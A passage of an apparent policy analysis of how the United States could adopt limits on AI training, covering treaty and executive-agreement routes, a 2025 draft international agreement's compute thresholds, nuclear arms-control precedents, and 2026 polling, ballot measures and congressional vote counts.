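| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Same force as a federal statute, if self-executing | The Senate receives the text before it votes | Presidents have left alone, but their power to do so is disputed |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Same force as a federal statute, if self-executing | Congress authorises or approves it by statute, and receives the text | As the statute provides; disputed if it is silent |
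| Sole executive agreement | None | Can override state law; usually gives way to a federal statute | Text and legal basis, in a monthly report | The president decides |
| Nonbinding commitment | None | None | Text and legal basis, if it is significant enough and no exemption applies | The president decides, without breaking international law |

The choice of form can decide whether an agreement passes. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 234–200 in the House and 61–38 in the Senate, and 61 senators would have been too few for a treaty. Congress can also approve agreements in advance, as it did in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorised the executive branch to make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. A similar statute on AI could set out the terms the United States would accept, and a later president could sign an agreement without another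 vote.

Courts have mostly refused to say which agreements must be treaties. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a federal appeals court held in 2001 that this was a political question, which courts do not decide. The State Department uses eight factors to choose the form of an agreement, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation and the preference of Congress. Under those factors, an agreement that seriously limited AI would be a poor candidate for approval by the president alone.

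Arms control has a stricter rule. A 1961 law, as amended, generally bars the executive from binding the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. A binding cap on the Pentagon's AI systems might well fall under that law. A cap on private AI training would be harder to bring under it, because a commercial language model is not obviously an armament.

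### What Congress gets to see

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send executive agreements to Congress. Since 2023, the amended act has also covered "qualifying" nonbinding instruments, roughly those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. Every month, the department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts and a description of the legal authority for each.

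The chair or ranking minority member of either committee can widen this duty by writing to the secretary of state about a nonbinding instrument, which then counts as qualifying. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

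The Act has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which are the bodies most likely to handle an understanding about military AI. It also doesn't clearly require officials to put nonbinding oral agreements in writing, as it does for binding ones, so a promise that two presidents made in conversation might never reach Congress.

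Congress learns from the notice what the president has promised, but the notice gives it no veto. Members would still have to pass a law to stop him.

### Leaving an agreement

A treaty is harder to join than an executive agreement, but may not be much harder to leave. The Constitution doesn't specify who can end a treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had consented to the treaty by a vote of 88–2.

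Brookings' *Congress's control over treaty exit* describes how withdrawals in Trump's first term revived the dispute over the power to leave treaties. One of those treaties was the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

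Congress can also undo a treaty's effect at home by passing a later statute, despite the two-thirds Senate vote that approved the treaty. If a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, American courts apply whichever came later, even if this puts the United States in breach of its international duties.

### Why an agreement would not bind companies by itself

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas. Although a treaty required it, police had not told him he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and dozens of others, and President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither the ruling nor Bush's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August.

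The Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the ruling. But it held that the treaties behind the ruling were not self-executing, meaning that ratification alone did not make them enforceable federal law. Only Congress could turn such a duty into domestic law, and the president could not do it with a memorandum.

An agreement to limit AI training would very probably also need a statute to take effect in American law. A typical clause would commit each government to prohibit training runs above some size. A court would read that as a promise by the United States to pass a law, and until Congress passed one, an American developer could exceed the limit without breaking the law. Lower courts have also held or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself create crimes or appropriate federal money, and a serious training limit would need penalties and paid inspectors.

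After the Senate consents to a treaty, Congress can take a long time to pass the law that carries it out. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74–26 in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998.

A treaty would be the hardest route to a limit on private training, because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then a statute passed by both houses. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress could approve the deal and impose the domestic limits in one bill. The statute would give the limits some protection from a later president, who might withdraw from the agreement without Congress but could not repeal the law. To keep that protection, Congress would have to avoid wording that ended the limits automatically on withdrawal.

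### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. The halt could last for decades.

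The draft sorts training runs by their size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, a developer needs no approval.
- For models that already exist, any further training run above 10^23 is banned.

The ban would begin at 10^24, which is a tenth of the cap considered earlier for domestic law and about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model today. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities a training run will produce.

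The limits on chips are meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with a small undeclared cluster would be very slow. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

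The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. These restrictions are its most intrusive part, but without them, better algorithms would weaken the chip limits, just as they would weaken a domestic cap. If the number of chips needed for the same work falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 16 chips could do four years from now what takes about 1,300 today.

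They leave domestic law to each government, which must pass or amend statutes "as necessary" to punish banned research. In the United States, the main clauses would need different routes:

| Clause | What officials could do under existing authority | What they could not do without a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Sponsor a voluntary pause under section 708 of the DPA | Stop a company that refuses |
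| Advance approval of medium runs | Demand reports under section 705 of the DPA, for a defence purpose | Make a developer wait for inspectors' approval |
| Register of chip clusters | Survey their owners under section 705 | Force owners to move chips into monitored facilities |
| Tracking of new chips | License exports and refuse sales to non-members | Track or limit production and sales within the United States |
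| Continuous monitoring of chip use | Monitor with the owner's consent | Send inspectors into an unwilling company's data centre |
| Research limits | Attach conditions to federal funding; restrict sharing with foreigners | Ban privately funded research |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Open a confidential reporting channel | Cancel non-disclosure agreements and punish retaliation |
| Intelligence sharing and consultation | Most of it | Spend money that Congress has not provided |

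Even the clauses that look easy have complications. For example, the Commerce Department could compile a register of clusters, but the confidentiality rule in section 705 would make it hard to share with a body that includes China.

Even a statute would have to satisfy the Constitution. The draft requires governments to stop anyone from assisting banned research, including by "teaching" or "publishing", which would invite a strong First Amendment challenge. The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. Compulsory inspections would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

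The draft would let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. But a federal appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty were not binding law in American courts. Congress would probably have to authorize an American agency to adopt each new threshold, as it would for a domestic cap.

### Could a president sign a ban alone?

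A president probably could not ban AI training through a sole executive agreement, which needs only the president's signature. Companies would sue, and the Supreme Court would probably hold that the president had no power to impose the ban. Advocates often ask for an "international agreement" on AI, a term that may wrongly suggest a signature would be enough.

That prediction seems right. A president who cannot order a training cap at home does not gain that power by promising China a cap. *Medellín* supports this, because President Bush was acting on an international obligation and still could not change the law in Texas.

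The president's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to move claims against Iran from American courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, largely because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of claims against foreign governments. Presidents have no comparable history of shutting down private research through international agreements.

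A sole executive agreement would work better for promises that the president can already keep, such as restricting chip exports to third countries or exchanging warnings about dangerous incidents. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change partly on the grounds that existing law was enough to carry it out, and the United States has since left the agreement twice.

### What lasted in nuclear arms control

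Presidents have used all these routes, and some less formal ones, to limit nuclear weapons. The results do not closely follow the number of votes.

| Measure | Form | Vote | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Article II treaty | Senate consented, 80–19 | Still in force; tests moved underground |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Congressional-executive agreement | Senate approved, 88–2; the House also approved overwhelmingly | Expired after five years, but both sides continued to observe it during further talks |
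| Reciprocal nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Parallel unilateral pledges | None | Both sides withdrew many short-range weapons, without inspections |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1999 | Article II treaty | Senate rejected it, 48–51 | An American moratorium begun in 1992 held anyway |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Nonbinding commitment | A bid to end debate on disapproval failed, 58–42 | The United States left in 2018 |

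The 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has lasted longest, partly because its negotiators left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering only the largest data centres at first.

The United States can make a major arms control agreement without an Article II treaty, as it did with the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. President Nixon submitted it to both houses of Congress, as the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 allowed. It was also easier to approve because it was short-term, and the two governments meant to replace it with a permanent agreement.

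The 1991 nuclear withdrawals are the best example of leaders acting quickly. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would bring home or destroy American nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made similar pledges eight days later. Neither leader needed a vote, because the weapons belonged to armed forces under their command. An American president could make the same kind of pledge about the Pentagon's AI systems, but not about models that belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of inspections was also a drawback, as American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises.

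The nuclear test ban got only 48 votes in the Senate in 1999, less than a simple majority, so it would have failed in any form that needed Congress's approval. The moratorium on testing began with a 1992 law, and later presidents kept it going, partly because the weapons laboratories had found other ways to check that old warheads still worked. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered new tests, although his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions. A pause on AI training would be under far more pressure, because developers would lose money every month it lasted.

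The 2015 Iran deal is the closest precedent for an AI bargain that a president makes under existing authority. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, which President Obama could grant under waivers that Congress had written into the sanctions laws. Congress gave itself time to review the deal, but a Senate filibuster blocked the opponents' resolution of disapproval. Three years later President Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In June 2026 Trump's administration signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran and reported it to Congress as nonbinding, the same form as the deal he had easily abandoned.

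### What talks with China can settle

After Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

American and Chinese officials don't need a Senate vote to run a communication channel. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, began in 1963 with a memorandum that never went to the Senate. Officials can also agree without a vote on what counts as a serious incident, compare methods of testing models, and make promises about their governments' conduct. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump could also offer export licences for chips in negotiations, unless Congress limits his freedom to grant them.

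The dialogue could also help prepare for a later agreement. American and Chinese engineers could test ways to count chips or distinguish AI training from other computing at a few data centres whose owners volunteered. Before Congress voted on a binding limit, the results would help it judge whether the limit could be enforced.

But the officials cannot use the dialogue to impose a training limit on American companies or let Chinese inspectors into a data centre whose owner objects. They also cannot promise that the next president will keep to what they agree.

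### The case against signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, supports talks but opposes any formal limits. R Street argues that an agreement holds back the country that honours it and helps the one that cheats, especially when cheating is hard to detect.

R Street gives two examples of arms treaties that went wrong. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the great powers' fleets, but Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and began to build without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI carries both risks and has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage that inspectors could measure.

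The Soviet example is a strong argument against an agreement without verification, but a much weaker one against an agreement with inspections, because the 1972 convention had no inspection system. Scher and colleagues would answer that computing power is equivalent to tonnage, and they cite the same naval treaty as a precedent for declaring assets. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but concede that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also admit that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

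R Street's objection is therefore strongest against limits on research, and weaker against limits on very large training runs. It hardly applies to an incident channel, which R Street favours. Even for large runs, an American statute would still bind American companies if China began to cheat. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the president suspend the domestic limits after certifying, with evidence, that another major party had broken the agreement. But this would also give a president who disliked the limits an easy way to drop them, unless Congress required a vote to keep them suspended for more than a few months.

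## Which measures depend on public support

Congress can pass an AI safety law that most voters never hear about. It passed the 2018 export control law as part of that year's defence bill, and California and New York passed their frontier AI laws without a mass campaign. The sponsors needed votes, technical advice and opponents who would accept the result.

Other measures also need public support strong enough to get them passed or keep them in force. Voters can provide it through elections and ballot measures, or by putting sustained pressure on officials. A measure is more likely to need this support if it has large, visible costs or organised opponents, if it is meant to last a long time, or if the president opposes it.

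Visible costs give people a reason to vote against the politicians who imposed them. In 1988 Congress added protection against catastrophic medical bills to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and funded it by charging beneficiaries, including a surtax on the better-off. Both houses approved the law by large majorities, but many older voters noticed the surtax long before they needed the benefit, and Congress repealed most of the law 17 months later. A pause in AI training could lose support in the same way. It might delay products and lower the value of people's retirement savings within weeks, while its main benefit would be preventing a disaster that voters would never see.

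Nearly every AI safety law has organised opponents, because its costs fall on a few rich companies while its benefits are spread over everyone. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that laws of this kind usually need a scandal or crisis, and an advocate who can use it to rouse the public. For example, Congress created federal safety standards for cars in 1966, after General Motors admitted it had hired detectives to investigate its critic Ralph Nader.

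The longer a measure is meant to last, the more it depends on public support, because each election is another chance to drop it. A one-time survey of developers needs the support of only one administration, but a training limit meant to last 20 years would have to stay in force through five presidential elections. A president who opposes a measure can veto the bill, which raises the number of votes needed in Congress, and can enforce the law weakly if it passes.

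A long government-ordered pause currently has all four features. A duty to report safety incidents costs little and faces fairly mild opposition, so its main obstacle is the president.

### The case for quiet work

The best-known account of policymaking without public attention is *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. Voters paid little attention to these rules, and managers' organisations usually got the ones they wanted, because they knew more than the politicians and journalists did and often sat on the working groups that drafted the rules. Voters did care about executive pay, which gave politicians a reason to answer to the public, and business lost much of its advantage.

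People who favour quiet work on AI safety argue first that it is faster. A specialist who persuades one senior official can get a testing programme started in months, and one who persuades a few committee staff can get a paragraph into the defence bill. A public campaign may take years to achieve either.

They also worry that public attention will turn AI safety into a partisan fight. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (2021) that the two parties still pass significant laws together on subjects that get little publicity. Frances Lee, a political scientist, found that Senate votes between 1981 and 2004 were more partisan when the subject was on the president's agenda, even if it had no obvious connection to left or right. The president's party had a reason to help him succeed, and his opponents had a reason to prevent it.

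Democratic and Republican voters still hold similar views on many AI safety questions, and that agreement is worth protecting. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that wants stronger regulation, found Democrats and Republicans within six points of each other on most of its main safety questions. In a September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI is developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that the partisan gap is growing. But a campaign that blames Trump for unsafe AI could easily widen it.

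The third argument is that warnings about overwhelmingly powerful AI may start a race between countries by persuading a government to build it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an attention hazard, because the harm comes from drawing attention to an idea that is already public. The argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because the American and Chinese governments now hold official talks about very powerful AI and would learn little from another campaign.

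Culpepper's research also gives safety advocates reason to be wary of working quietly. In his cases, the quiet setting helped business because business had expertise and access, which AI developers also have. Advocates can therefore expect to do well in private when the companies accept a measure, as most accept voluntary testing, and badly when it would cost the companies a lot. Quiet work remains useful for technical choices inside a law, such as which tests a developer must run, but it is a poor way to get a compute cap.

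### The case for mass politics

An industry can far outspend its opponents and still lose once voters are paying attention. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. No individual had ever given so much in one election cycle. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the industry's well-funded political groups struggled to turn their money into victories. On local ballot measures about data centres, the industry lost nearly every vote, although companies and their allies spent about 100 times as much as the citizens' campaigns. That spending estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on one side of the fight.

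Voters can also punish officials directly. In Piqua, Ohio, they banned data centres by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the state shut down its automatic permit system as a result, but Abbott still lost the election.

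The second argument for mass politics is that it can bind later governments. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. In Ohio, campaigners want to put a constitutional amendment against large data centres on the 2027 ballot.

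Congress has no such device, and public enthusiasm for a federal law usually fades after it passes. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happened to major American reforms after they passed and why some lasted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, with support from both parties. But Congress could still create new breaks, and few groups had a strong interest in a simple tax code, so the breaks returned. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, was much more durable. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and older ones rebuilt their networks, and both then had too much invested in the new system to want the old one back.

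Patashnik's work suggests that a popular AI safety law could still be weakened over time unless it gave somebody a lasting reason to defend it. A duty to commission yearly audits would do this, because auditors would hire staff and build a business around it. A pause would be much harder to sustain, since almost nobody would earn a living from it. Local limits on data centres may even gain support from the owners of existing ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) predicts that existing data centres will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

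Advocates of a pause have begun to organise on a larger scale. AP reports that in early December a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

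The nuclear freeze movement is a mixed precedent for an AI campaign. It drew enormous crowds and won most of its statewide referendums in 1982. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278–149, but the resolution was nonbinding, the Senate rejected a similar one, and President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout. Reagan later signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, though historians still disagree about how much the movement influenced him. An AI campaign could likewise win strong public support for a simple demand without getting a law that carries it out.

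### Whether it is wrong to bypass voters

Some people object to quiet strategies even if they work. They argue that building machines that might escape human control would affect everyone, so a few officials and specialists have no right to decide alone whether to do it.

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), where he used the word "guardianship" for rule by people who supposedly know best. He argued that experts know more than voters about how a weapon works, but decisions about its use also depend on moral judgements and on how much risk is worth taking. Technical training does not make anyone better at those. Similarly, an AI engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, but has no special authority to decide what chance is acceptable in return for faster medical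 research.

One reply is that voters rarely decide technical questions directly. They elect a Congress, which gives powers to agencies, and they can replace the people who use those powers badly. This is a good defence of an agency that acts within a clear statute and publishes what it does. It is a weaker defence of a president who interprets an old law to cover something Congress never considered, or of a programme that officials keep secret.

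A stronger reply is that waiting for Congress to act leaves company executives to decide how fast to build these systems, and no voter chose them either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who objects to decisions made without the public should therefore object to the current arrangement too.

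The objection is most convincing against decisions that later voters could not undo. If an official delays a model by 30 days, the public can still choose differently next month. But a secret decision to let AI systems run a weapons programme, or to release the weights of a dangerous model, may be irreversible. Officials who use an existing power in an emergency can answer much of the objection by explaining the decision publicly and asking Congress to approve it within a fixed time.

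Mass campaigns are not automatically fairer, because many people vote based on a slogan, and a ten-year ban restricts later voters who were too young to take part. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens study a difficult issue for up to a year and then announce their conclusions. Such an assembly could advise Congress on acceptable levels of AI risk, but advocates of quick action think there may not be enough time for it.

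### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. AI contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% chose "crucial" and 33% chose "major", but they say the question was only about data centres.

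The figure doesn't mean that most voters chose a candidate because of AI. A voter can consider several factors major, and people tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most considered the economy or the state of democracy the top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump.

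The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding a specific question. National Law Review counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on November 3, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. WOWO cites a count of 47 measures, with 44 results against data centres, one in favour and two still undecided. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year, which has 47 decided measures, 46 of them with results for greater limits. The totals differ partly because they cover different dates, and probably also because the trackers differ in what they count as one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, held four separate votes on zoning changes.

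The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Capital B reports that more than half of the ballot measures on data centres came from citizens' initiatives. The margins were often very large. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and in Perry, Ohio, 87% approved restrictions (WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)). But these places were not a random sample of the country, because nearly half were in Ohio and residents are most likely to organise a vote where a developer has proposed a project nearby.

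The measures will also affect computing power less than their margins suggest. Many cap a project's electricity use or impose a temporary moratorium instead of a permanent ban. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

### Polls on safety rules and a pause

Large majorities of Americans want AI safety rules, but far fewer want development to stop, at least when pollsters offer a milder choice. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The poll offered four options on the pace of development, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the results for all four. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos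 poll of 1,277 adults that ended a few days earlier.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | What US companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |
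| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

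Measured support among Americans for something like a pause ranges from 21% to 82%, depending on the poll question. The 82% figure is the least reliable, because the question offered no alternative and survey respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The choice of alternative matters a lot, since support for the ban triples when the only other option is no regulation. Quinnipiac's 30% is probably the fairest estimate of support for a full stop, because people could also choose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

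Support for rules is more stable. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, 65% to 22%. The survey used opt-in online panels, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but Quinnipiac's results point the same way.

This evidence does not show how support would hold up against a well-funded campaign. The September polls did not mention higher prices, lost investment or a fall in retirement savings. Quinnipiac found that 69% of Americans think it is important that the United States keep competing with China on AI, and an advertisement against a pause would surely say that China was not pausing. In a poll from early 2026, 63% of voters also lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar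 jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).

The public is less enthusiastic about international action than about domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Winning public support for a treaty with China would be harder than for an agreement with allies.

### Whether anger at data centres is support for safety law

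Opponents of data centres mostly talk about electricity bills. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, found that Ohio voters connected the projects with the cost of living, and also worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy. National Law Review lists similar themes. A law requiring developers to test models for biological weapons risks would not address these concerns.

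Views on data centres are somewhat connected to views on AI itself. In CBS News' exit poll (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says data centres stand for voters' fears about losing their jobs to AI as well as about energy prices. Data centres are also more visible to most Americans than safety tests of frontier models.

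The AI Policy Institute ran the most direct test of how far the two concerns overlap. It gave voters two versions of a choice about a local data centre and worded the ban the same way in both.

| Alternative to a ban | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| A data centre whose AI systems are subject to guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

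Support for the ban fell by 19 points, or a third, when the data centre came with guardrails, so a substantial minority of opponents might accept AI rules instead of a ban. The drop probably overstates demand for safety law, because the guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining as well as protections against extreme risks. Some people may have changed their answer only because of the retraining.

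Quinnipiac's polls also suggest that opinion on local data centres can change separately from opinion on AI. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed.

Congress can respond to the anger about electricity without regulating AI models. Crowell & Moring reports that the Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change the permitting process and direct federal energy regulators to protect customers from data centres' energy costs. That is more support than any frontier safety bill has shown in the Senate. If the Act becomes law, many members will be able to tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

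Some candidates connected local opposition to data centres with AI safety. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's incoming senator, wants to ban superintelligence. Their victories give safety advocates allies in Congress, but other members who won by attacking high electricity prices have made no promise about model testing.

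### The vote count for January 2027

Democrats will have 56 senators, including allied independents, and at least 259 representatives. Lau and colleagues give the House result as at least 259–173, which leaves three seats undecided. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a measure, its sponsors need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
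|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, sponsors would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Either way, an override would be harder in the Senate, where sponsors would need a quarter of Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House.

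Absences would make a treaty easier to approve. If four Republican senators stayed away, approval would take 64 votes, two-thirds of the remaining 96, so the treaty would need eight Republicans instead of 11.

A moderate bill seems able to win four Republican senators. In the House, the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republican voters supported mandatory safety tests before release. Democrats are less likely to vote together for stronger measures. Some would probably oppose a bill like Senator Sanders's pause, and each Democratic senator who did would raise the number of Republicans needed by one.

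Four Republican senators are enough only if the president signs the bill, and overriding a veto would take eleven. Trump would probably veto a mandatory safety law, and Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in his first term, on the annual defence bill. AP-NORC found that 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI, but a president in his last term has little to fear from voters. Republican senators who plan to run again have more reason to worry, especially since Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whose opponent called him "the face of data centers", lost in a state that Trump had carried three times. A campaign for a mandatory law before 2029 would therefore do best to concentrate on the Republican senators most at risk of a similar defeat.
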